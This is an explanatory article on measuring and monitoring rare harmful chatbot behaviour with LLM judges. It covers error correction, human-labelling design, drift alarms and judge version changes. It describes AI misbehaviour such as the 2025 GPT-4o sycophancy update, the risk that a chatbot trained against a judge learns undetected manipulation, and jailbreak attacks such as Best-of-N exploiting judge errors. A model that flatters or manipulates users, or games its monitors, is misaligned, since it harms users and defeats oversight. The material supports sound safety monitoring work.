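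On real Chatbot Arena votes, with humans labelling a tenth of 414 to 494 comparisons, the tuned 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The plain intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and Rogan–Gladen's were 76 to 96, so wide that they are almost useless for judging which chatbot people prefer. These results favour the tuned method, but none of the tests had a prevalence close to one in 300.

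### When the error rates are known only within bounds

Another way to reduce the noise is to rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to set a range for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false-positive rate. By default, each range has a 75% probability of containing the true value. The method then finds the prevalence, and the error rates within those ranges, that together best fit all the human and judge labels.

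This accepts a small bias in exchange for less noise. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, it reduced average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence and uses a separate range for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

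If the ranges are wrong, however, more data doesn't remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that an error in sensitivity matters θ/(1 − θ) times as much as an equal error in the false-positive rate, where θ is the prevalence. At the companion service's prevalence, the error in the false-positive rate matters about 300 times as much as the one in sensitivity. Five false positives in 1,000 harmless items give a range of about 0.34% to 0.88% for the false-positive rate. If the judge flags 0.80% of all items, that range allows any prevalence from zero to about 0.5%, so the method can't make up for too few labels.

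An operator may only need to show that prevalence is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate that the judge would report if prevalence were exactly at the limit, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose the companion operator wants to show with 95% confidence that prevalence is below 0.5%. It has 150,000 judge verdicts from a month of uniform sampling, and human labels for 1,000 harmless items and 100 true cases.

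At a prevalence of 0.5%, the judge's measured rate would be 0.95%. After the allowance, the measured rate has to be below 0.58% to pass, so the chatbot fails at 0.80%, even though its true prevalence is well under the limit. If the operator knew the error rates exactly, the cutoff would be 0.91% and the chatbot would pass. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap" and found it in their experiments for every practical method they compared. One of those methods, prediction-powered inference, had more power than their test but gives less insight into how the judge errs.

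### Where to spend the human labels

Choosing items for human labeling at random from all traffic wastes most of the labels on plainly harmless items. The operator already has the judge's verdicts and can use them to choose which items to label, since every false positive is among the items the judge flagged and every miss is among those it cleared. The table shows a month of the mixed design.

| Stratum (invented figures) | Positive verdicts per month | True cases among them | Items cleared per month | True cases among them |
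|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 13,855 | 13,554 | 61,445 | 1,506 |
| Unflagged, high-risk | 665 | 429 | 47,035 | 48 |
| Rest | 147 | 12 | 26,853 | 1.4 |

Human review is most valuable for the 812 positive verdicts outside the flagged stratum. Reading them all removes every false positive from the two strata where false positives do the most damage. In the "rest" stratum alone, this means reading about 34 items a week to confirm about three cases. Positive verdicts on flagged items are nearly always right, so reviewing a random 200 of them is enough.

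To estimate sensitivity, humans can label a random 500 of the flagged items that the judge cleared. They should find about 12 missed cases, which puts the judge's sensitivity in that stratum at 90%, give or take about 2.5 points. If the operator assumes the same sensitivity elsewhere, these 1,512 human labels a month give a prevalence estimate with a standard error of about 0.017 points. The standard error would be 0.013 points with a perfect judge, and 0.15 points if the same number of human labels were spread at random over all traffic, without the judge.

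The assumption about sensitivity is hard to check. About one cleared item in 1,000 is a missed case in the high-risk stratum, and about one in 20,000 in the rest, so random checks at any affordable scale would find almost none. The operator can instead have people write or collect subtle cases and mix them into the judge's queue, but this measures sensitivity only for the kinds of cases people thought of.

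Both samples have to be random within each stratum and verdict, rather than collections of memorable or difficult examples, and the operator has to weight the results to account for the share it sampled. If an operator measured specificity only on harmless flagged items, which look suspicious by definition, it might find 97%. Applying that figure to all traffic would subtract 3 percentage points from a measured rate of 0.80% and give a negative prevalence. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing their validation items from the same probability sample as the daily estimate.

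*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used a similar design to check a judge that assessed whether models accurately described their own hidden behaviour. The study divided responses into 32 groups by test setting, method and judge verdict, and sampled up to seven from each, for a total of 173. The human raters saw neither the verdict nor the method. Because the sample deliberately overrepresented rare verdicts, the judge's overall accuracy on it would mostly have reflected the sampling, so the study reports precision and recall for each verdict and reweights its corrected estimates.

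The companion operator should likewise hide the judge's verdicts from its reviewers and mix some cleared items into their queue.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate and corrects it when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The companion judge's false-positive rate is more than six tenths of its measured rate, so its operator should correct every figure it reports.

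### Labelling only the positive verdicts

Many teams label only the items the judge flags, because cleared items rarely contain violations. Multiplying the measured rate by the share of flags that humans confirm removes the false positives, but it doesn't add back the violations the judge missed. In the companion example, this gives 0.80% × 38% = 0.30%, which is 10% too low.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used positive-only labels to study judges of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot produce harmful content. The researchers ran five attack methods on four chatbots and had one judge screen the replies. People then labelled only the 6,642 replies the judge marked as harmful, and agreed with it on 1,437 (22%).

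The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, balanced so that half were harmful for each combination of attack and chatbot. Average accuracy was slightly better than guessing, and it varied with the attack, the chatbot and the topic. One judge correctly classified 45% of replies to direct harmful requests when the chatbot was Llama 3.1 8B, but 58% when it was Gemma 27B. Changing the decision threshold didn't help much. On the Llama replies, another judge's AUROC ranged from 0.48, worse than guessing, to 0.64, depending on the attack.

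These errors changed the study's conclusions about the attacks. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful, so it tends to find the judge's false positives. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but after correction for precision it was the least successful.

The accuracy figures understate how well the judges would do on all replies, because the screening removed the obvious refusals, which almost any judge would have cleared correctly, and kept the harmless replies that had already misled one judge. The judges were also specialised safety models from 2024, not current frontier models. The evidence is strong that a judge's accuracy can change with the source of the text, but it is a weak guide to how accurate a frontier judge would be on companion chat.

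The study also cannot show how many harmful replies the first judge cleared. That gap would matter more to an operator that trained its chatbot to avoid positive verdicts, because the chatbot could learn to manipulate users in ways the judge doesn't recognise. The measured rate would fall, and human checks of the remaining positives would not reveal the problem.

### Reusing human labels after the chatbot changes

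Human labels are expensive, so an operator may want to keep using last month's labels after replacing the chatbot's model. Whether those labels are still usable depends on what has changed. The table shows the old corrections applied in two situations.

| Situation (invented figures) | True prevalence | Measured rate | Rogan–Gladen, old error rates | Plain prediction-powered inference, old gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
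| Before the change | 0.335% | 0.80% | 0.335% | 0.335% |
| Prevalence halves | 0.168% | 0.65% | 0.168% | 0.185% |
| False-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 0.7% | 0.335% | 1.00% | 0.56% | 0.53% |

If only the prevalence changes, Rogan–Gladen remains correct. Lee and colleagues consider this its main advantage, and in their simulations it was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased when the share of correct answers differed between the human-labelled set and the test set. Using the old gap in prediction-powered inference introduces bias. The bias is small here because most of the gap comes from false positives on harmless items, whose number hardly changes.

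But a new chatbot model may also change how often the judge errs. If the new model writes more warmly and the judge misclassifies more of that warmth as flattery, both methods show flattery rising by at least 59% even though it hasn't changed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly correcting for a judge's errors can go wrong. Two judges marked the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam questions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind. Rogan–Gladen, using the same error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and the confidence intervals excluded the true difference by a wide margin. PPI++, using separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

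Fiedler recommends checking the judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) on each model's answers before sharing labels between models. A low J makes the corrections unstable, and a large difference in J means the judge treats the two models differently. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

This check would not protect the companion operator. Its judge has a J of 0.895, which looks excellent, and the damaging rise in false positives shown in the table would lower it only to 0.893. When cases are rare, the operator should check the false-positive rate directly. In the week after a model change, people can read the roughly 190 positive verdicts that the mixed design produces outside the flagged stratum. If they reject a much larger share than before, the operator should stop using the old correction. The judge can also change over time,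 so it needs the same kind of check.

### When the human reviewers disagree

All these corrections assume the human label is correct. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 chatbot responses in serious mental-health situations, including emotional reliance on the chatbot. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time. If half the responses were undesirable and the clinicians made independent mistakes, that rate would imply each was right only about 82–87% of the time.

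People would agree far more often on ordinary chat than on those hard conversations. But the items a judge marks are hard too, so reviewers' mistakes there can undo much of the correction. In the rest of the companion's traffic, the judge produces the equivalent of 4,498 false positives a day. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of them, that adds 450 cases, as many as there are real ones. A majority vote of three independent reviewers with the same error rate would reduce this to about 126.

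Pinterest checks its judge against majority votes of three people. In two policy areas, Dobi and colleagues compared such votes with the decisions of a single trained reviewer, using labels by policy experts as the reference. The majority vote's F1 score was 3.4 points higher than the reviewer's in one area and 2.7 points higher in the other. The F1 score for a majority of three language-model verdicts was within 1.8 and 0.6 points of the reviewer's.

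More votes help less when reviewers disagree because the policy is vague. Pinterest's experts usually find that the judge's false positives are borderline content. Reviewers could also disagree about a companion chatbot that tells a lonely user "I'm always here for you", and a fourth opinion wouldn't settle it. The operator can send such items to the people who wrote the policy and use their decisions to clarify it. Until then, the operator should publish two prevalence estimates, one that counts disputed items as cases and one that doesn't. If the gap between them is larger than the width of the confidence interval, extra judge calls won't make the result more certain.

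### Blind spots that models share

A second or third judge model can replace some human checks only if the models make different mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models check whether labels were valid. All 14 recognised the same 58% of valid labels but only 2% of invalid ones, and all 14 missed the same 26% of invalid labels. If each model had independently missed 80% of the invalid labels, all 14 would have missed only about 4% of them.

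*A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same pattern among safety judges, which were consistently wrong on some types of harmful request even though they agreed almost unanimously. When all the other judges had misjudged a reply, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. Agreement between models can therefore show which items are ambiguous, but it can't replace human labels.

Models from the same family may be especially likely to share mistakes, because they tend to have similar training data and methods, but the evidence for this is thin. In biology, one of Fiedler's judges, Gemma 4, was much worse at marking answers from Gemma 3, a model in its own family, than answers from Qwen (J of 0.18 against 0.53). But Mistral Large, an unrelated judge, had nearly as large a difference, so the cause may have been Gemma 3's answers rather than the shared family. A judge from another family is still a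 sensible choice, as long as the operator doesn't treat the different family as proof of independence.

For the companion operator, the most worrying overlap is between the judge's errors and the first tier's, particularly if the first tier learned from the judge's verdicts. Cases end up in the rest because the first tier gave their warm wording a low score, and the same wording may mislead the judge. Suppose the judge catches only 20% of those 450 daily cases, or 90. After human reviewers remove its false positives, the operator divides 90 by the 90% sensitivity it measured on flagged items and gets 100 cases. The estimated prevalence is then 0.30% instead of 0.335%, and the first tier's recall appears to be 67% instead of 60%.

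## Detecting drift and finding its cause

Drift is a change that alters a measured rate, whether in the chatbot's behaviour, the traffic, the first-tier classifier or the judge. The operator has to notice it quickly and then work out which of the four has changed, because rewriting the judge's prompt won't fix a chatbot that has started to flatter people.

### An update that leaves the flags unchanged

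Suppose the companion service installs a new chatbot model, and the share of true cases in the rest of the traffic rises from 0.05% to 0.20%, or from 450 cases a day to 1,800 (all figures in this example are invented). The new flattery is mild enough that first-tier scores don't change. Overall prevalence rises from 0.335% to 0.47%, and the classifier's recall falls from 60% to 43%. An operator that reviews only flagged items sees no difference, because it still gets 10,000 flags a day, of which 20% are true cases.

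The mixed design's random baseline includes about 900 items a day from the rest, or 6,300 a week. The table shows how well a weekly count of cases among those items would reveal the update. The calculations treat the old rate as known and use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

| What the operator counts each week (invented figures) | Expected before | Expected after | Alarm at | False alarms per normal week | Chance of catching the update in a week |
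|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cases found by a perfect judge | 3.2 | 12.6 | 7 | 4% | 97% |
| Positive verdicts from a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity | 34 | 43 | 45 | 5% | 39% |
| The same verdicts after people remove the false positives | 2.8 | 11.3 | 7 | 3% | 93% |

The realistic judge produces about 31 false positives a week whether or not the chatbot has changed, and these nearly hide the signal. People can recover most of the signal by reading 34 to 43 positive verdicts a week. This assumes that the judge detects the new flattery as well as the old. If it detected only 20% of the additional cases, the alarm would go off in about one week in five.

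If the judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.5% to 0.7%, as considered earlier, the weekly count of positive verdicts would rise from 34 to 47. The real fourfold rise in cases increases the count by less.

The old rate is never known exactly. A month of the mixed design finds about 13.5 cases in the rest, with a standard error of 3.7. If the true rate is one standard error above the estimate, an alarm set at seven cases a week goes off in 11% of normal weeks, so the operator should set the threshold from several months of data.

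It is important to monitor the rest separately because the update is harder to detect in the whole random baseline. Across those 7,000 items a week, it raises the expected count from 23 to 33, and an alarm with a similar false-alarm rate would catch it only about half the time. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same problem in simulated monitoring of chatbot answers. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate tests for each topic could detect it with the same number of judge calls. But running separate tests increases the overall chance of a false alarm. Three strata with a 4% weekly rate each would give a false alarm in about 12% of weeks, so each needs a stricter threshold.

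### Three kinds of alarm

A fixed-window test compares the rate in one period, p̂, with the normal rate, p₀:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of items reviewed, and a large z is evidence of a rise. The test is easy to explain, and the operator can work out its power in advance. When cases are rare, exact Poisson probabilities are more reliable than z. In the example, seven cases give a z of 2.2, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%, but the true rate is 4%.

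Repeating this test every week makes false alarms accumulate. A 4% rate per week means a false alarm every 24 weeks on average, and an 89% chance of at least one in a year. For the same reason, Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023), in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*, advise hospitals against monitoring death rates by repeating such tests over successive periods. Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. In Li's simulations, a z-test on a rolling window, repeated after every new observation, gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

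A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from one item to the next:

S = max(0, previous S + W)

W is ln(p₁/p₀) for a true case and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) for a harmless item, where p₁ is the higher rate the operator wants to detect. If p₀ is 0.05% and p₁ is 0.20%, each true case adds 1.39 to S and each harmless item subtracts 0.0015. S cannot fall below zero, so a long normal period doesn't cancel out later evidence. The operator raises an alarm when S passes a set limit.

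Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) explain in *E-detectors* that when both rates are known, no other method with the same frequency of false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. In practice the operator has to guess p₁. If the rate in the example only doubled, a chart designed for a fourfold rise would take about 16 days to detect the increase, no faster than the weekly count.

The third kind of test stays valid however often the operator looks. It works like a series of bets that the rate has risen:

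M = previous M × (1 + λ(X − p₀))

M starts at 1, and X is 1 for a true case and 0 otherwise. λ is the size of the bet, which the operator must choose before seeing the item. If the rate is still p₀, M does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The verdicts don't have to be independent, which helps when one conversation or news event affects many items. With a λ of 3, each true case roughly quadruples M and each harmless item shrinks it by 0.15%.

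A test that has run for a long time reacts slowly. After a normal month, M would typically be below one billionth, and it would need about three weeks to recover after the update. Shin and colleagues solve this by repeatedly restarting the bets. In a simple version, the operator resets M to 1 at the start of each day if it is below 1. The guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms. For example, if the alarm goes off when M reaches 168, false alarms will be at least 168 days apart on average.

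| Test on cases in the rest, with a perfect judge (invented figures) | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a fourfold rise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weekly count, alarm at 7 | 24 weeks | 7 days |
| CUSUM, alarm at 4.4 | 24 weeks | 3.5 days |
| Betting test with daily restarts, alarm at 168 | at least 24 weeks | 5 days |

For routine monitoring, the companion operator could run a CUSUM on human-confirmed cases, or the betting test if it doubts that the cases are independent. The fixed-window test is best for a single comparison planned in advance, such as the two weeks after a known update.

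Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, deal with a normal rate that is itself an estimate. They combine a few human labels with many model labels, and raise an alarm when:

lower bound on the average rate so far > upper bound on the normal rate + tolerance

The tolerance lets the operator ignore changes too small to matter, and the method limits the total chance of a false alarm however long monitoring lasts. But an average over the whole period responds slowly. After 20 normal weeks, a fourfold rise would take ten weeks to double the average, even without sampling noise. An operator using this method should start a new average after each chatbot update.

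### Pinterest's weekly alerts

The threshold for Pinterest's alerts is the smallest change between two seven-day averages that its sample can reliably detect. Dobi and colleagues calculate it as:

smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/7) × σ

σ is the standard error of one day's estimate. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, the 0.84 gives 80% power, and the 2/7 comes from comparing two averages of seven days each. Dividing the result by prevalence gives the relative change.

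Pinterest can detect a change of 5.0% in one policy area with 10,000 labels a day, 6.0% in a second with 50,000, and 6.5% in a third with 100,000. The areas differ in prevalence and in the quality of their risk scores, which is why those with more labels don't have smaller detectable changes.

These figures are a best case, because correlated daily errors increase the variance of a weekly average by a factor of:

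1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/7) × ρₖ

The sum runs over gaps of k = 1 to 6 days, and ρₖ is the correlation between errors k days apart. If the correlation is 0.3 for consecutive days, 0.09 for a two-day gap, and so on, the smallest detectable change is about 30% larger, which raises the 32% given earlier for the mixed design to 41%. Dobi and colleagues therefore check their thresholds against past fluctuations in the data.

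Pinterest also found that, in many policy areas, inconsistent labels on ambiguous content and shifts in the mix of topics often cause more of the daily fluctuation than sampling error does. It doesn't give a breakdown, so it is unclear how much these effects raise the 5–6.5%. Where inconsistent labels are the problem, collecting more labels from the same judge won't help, so Pinterest improves the prompt and has people check selected items.

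The companion operator has a much smaller sample, so sampling error is probably still its main problem after people have removed the judge's false positives.

### Checking whether the judge has changed

Some providers let customers pin the judge to one model version, which reduces the risk of unnoticed changes but doesn't remove it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may still change their software or hardware, or modify the model itself, for example in response to new jailbreaks. The paper's method tracks the probabilities a model assigns to the words it returns, and can detect a change as small as one step of further training. But only 23% of the endpoints reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned these probabilities.

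A frozen set works with any judge. The operator stores some human-labeled items, never changes them, and regularly has the current judge review them again. A new chatbot model or a different group of users cannot affect these items, so a change in the verdicts beyond random variation must come from the judge or its instructions.

Li tested this on chatbot answers that people had already rated. In each simulated stream of 1,200 items, the judge changed after the first 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave slightly higher scores. With 200 frozen items and one re-judged for every five new ones, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 items. With 50 frozen items and one re-judged for every 20 new ones, it detected the change in only four runs.

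A stricter judge is more dangerous because its lower scores can look like a decline in the chatbot. Li gave the same judge a harsher prompt and attributed the change to the judge if the frozen set triggered an alarm before the main monitor or within 300 items after it. This method correctly identified the judge change in 110 of 120 runs. In a related test with a larger artificial shift, a small frozen set and a wait of only 50 items, it misattributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs. Having the judge rescore the frozen set too rarely can therefore give false confidence in the diagnosis.

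The rule also attributes drift to the judge when both the judge and the chatbot have changed. In half of the 120 runs, the chatbot had got worse too. After a judge alarm, the operator still has to check the chatbot, using verdicts from a judge version it trusts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examined deliberate judge upgrades by having old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen became more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma became stricter by a similar amount on a set of specially chosen proposals, but by only 0.11 on a broader set, where the difference could have been chance. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, relevant explanation for each. So an operator cannot assume that a newer judge will be stricter, or even better.

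Judge drift can involve three problems, each with its own remedy. If all scores have moved up or down but the ranking is the same, the operator can recalibrate them. If the ranking has changed, the operator has to re-score the old items with the new judge or keep the old judge. If the judge no longer distinguishes good items from bad, the operator shouldn't use it. The operator can usually tell the three apart with a check of about 200 calls.

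The companion operator would have to adapt that check because Zhang and Yang treat a judge as broken if more than half its scores are identical, and a good companion judge clears over 99% of ordinary items. The frozen set should therefore contain many true cases, for example 100 true cases and 100 harmless items that people found hard to classify. Re-judging that set costs $7.20.

Such a set can show that the judge has changed, but not how much the change affects ordinary traffic. The chosen proposals overstated the shift for Gemma but understated it when Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. The two GPT versions gave different pass/fail results for 12.5% of the chosen proposals, compared with 33% of the broader set.

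To measure the effect on its own figures, the operator can run the new judge on 5,000 stored items from the random baseline and compare the results with the old judge's verdicts, which are already on file. The new judge's calls cost $180. If the false-positive rate has risen from 0.5% to 0.7%, the sample will contain about 35 false positives instead of 25. People only need to read the items on which the two versions disagree. Rerunning the old version on some of the items shows how often verdicts change by chance.

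The operator should keep the judge's failed outputs separate from its "neither" verdicts. If the software treated an unreadable answer as harmless, a formatting change in the judge would look like an improvement in the chatbot. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes failed outputs, and how the system handles them, in its audit of eight judges.

Even an unchanged judge can become less accurate. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge that agrees less with people because the items it grades have changed. For example, a new chatbot model might flatter users in a way the judge has never seen. The judge's results on the frozen set would still look normal because the set contains only old items, so it doesn't replace human checks of new ones.

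### Separating the four causes

The operator should check the judge first, because the other comparisons depend on its verdicts.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Re-judge the frozen set, and run old and new versions on the same items | Verdicts change although the items have not |
| First tier | Score the same items with both versions, and estimate prevalence under each | The number of flags changes but prevalence does not |
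| Users | Recalculate the new rate with the old mix of traffic | Most of the rise disappears |
| Chatbot | Compare old and new versions on similar users in the same week | The new version has a higher rate |

Scoring a stored month of baseline items with the old and new first-tier classifiers shows whether the new one flags more. The weighted prevalence estimate should stay about the same whichever classifier's scores are used for sampling. If the two estimates differ by more than chance, the likely cause is a mistake in the sampling, such as wrongly recorded probabilities. Splitting one day's budget between the two classifiers gives each estimate a standard error of about 0.10 points, so it takes several days to detect anything but a large mistake.

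To test whether users explain a rise, the operator combines the new rates with the old traffic mix:

rate at the old mix = sum of (old share of traffic × new rate) over all groups

Suppose more people talk about family quarrels over a holiday, so high-risk items rise from 9% to 12% of traffic and the rest falls from 90% to 87%. Prevalence rises from 0.335% to 0.364%, but it is still 0.335% when reweighted to the old traffic mix, so the change in what users discuss explains the whole rise. After the hypothetical chatbot update, prevalence reweighted to the old mix is 0.47%, so a change in what users discuss explains none of that rise.

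The groups should depend on things the chatbot doesn't control, such as the topic of the user's first message or how long the user has had an account. Suppose the groups are based on the chatbot's replies instead, and a new version gives in to pushback more often. That version creates more high-risk items, and holding their share constant would hide part of the harm. Over several months, the chatbot can also change who uses it, since a more flattering version may attract people who want flattery.

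The best way to test the chatbot is to assign users at random to the old or new version during a rollout. Both groups then use the service over the same period, and the same judge reads the replies they receive. If each version serves half the users and the judge reads 900 items a day from the rest across both versions, two weeks should yield about 3 cases from the old version and 13 from the new one, enough to detect the difference about four times in five. If everyone has already switched, the operator can give old user messages to both versions and compare their replies, but this doesn't show how users would have reacted.

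A record of every change makes all these checks easier. Pinterest stores the prompt, policy and model versions for each daily run. Dobi and colleagues also re-label past samples periodically after policies change, so that old and new figures remain comparable. A companion operator can re-label a month's baseline for $1,080. It should also avoid changing the judge and the chatbot in the same week.

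### The rise in Anthropic's feedback data

The cause of a trend can be hard to find, as the study of disempowerment potential in Claude conversations shows. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time using the rated conversations described earlier, which date from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

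A change in the judge is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers rated the whole period with the same models and instructions. But they did not report checking the judge's accuracy separately for each month, so the judge may have made different errors on text from newer Claude models.

A change in topics explains only part of the rise. The six riskiest topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users also showed more signs of vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether users had become more vulnerable or more open about it, or whether different people had started rating conversations.

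The choice to leave a rating could have produced a rise by itself. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 500 about simple failures, such as broken code, and 20 with disempowerment potential. If a better model cuts the ratings about failures to 200, the same 20 conversations rise from 2.0% to 2.9% of the sample, although neither the risky replies nor the people who received them have changed. (These numbers are invented, but the researchers suggest this mechanism.)

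The chatbot is also a possible cause. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months instead of jumping at the release. Sharma and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute the increase to any single cause and that several probably contributed.

A random sample of all conversations from each month would have removed the effect of who chose to leave a rating. Separating changes in Claude from changes in its users would still have required comparing old and new models on the same conversations or on randomly assigned users. A companion operator that wants to keep this option has to store a small random sample for longer than its other data, which reduces users' privacy. Storing only the old verdicts would be more private, but a new judge could not review the original conversations.

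### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. The updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

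Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on standard sets of prompts, ran safety evaluations and had experienced staff talk to it. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The model did well on the test prompts, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some staff felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

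The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

A random sample could have helped most during the A/B test. OpenAI had already given the two versions to different users at the same time, which is the comparison needed to distinguish a change in the chatbot from a change in its users. But the metrics measured approval, which sycophancy can increase. A judge with a rubric for sycophancy could have scored random replies from each version.

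The number of replies needed depends on how much the behaviour increased, which OpenAI doesn't report. If a broad definition of sycophancy had covered 5% of replies before and 10% after, about 430 replies from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the change. If only serious cases counted, and they doubled from the companion example's 0.335%, the same chance would have required about 7,000 replies from each version. Judging all 14,000 at 3.6 cents each would have cost about $500. Both estimates assume a perfect judge.

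Sampling alone would not have been enough to catch the change, because a judge checks the sampled replies only for the problems its rubric covers. OpenAI had research projects on emotional reliance and on chatbots that mirror their users, but had not made them part of its launch process. A judge checking only for dangerous instructions or false statements could have passed thousands of flattering replies. Even with the right rubric, a judge that favored warm replies, as users did, might have missed the change.

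After the launch, a random baseline might not have revealed the problem any sooner than users did. With 1,000 random items a day and a perfect judge, the companion operator would detect a doubling of prevalence within two days only about two thirds of the time. OpenAI recognised the problem in about two days, helped by user feedback. The change was large and sudden enough for people to notice. A slower increase, or one limited to a few lonely users, would probably have drawn less attention, and a random baseline would then have had a clearer advantage.

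Restoring the old version also tests whether the update caused the rise in sycophancy. If sycophancy falls back to its earlier level while the users and the judge stay the same, the update was the cause. This doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy. To confirm that, it would have needed to test versions of the model with one change removed at a time.
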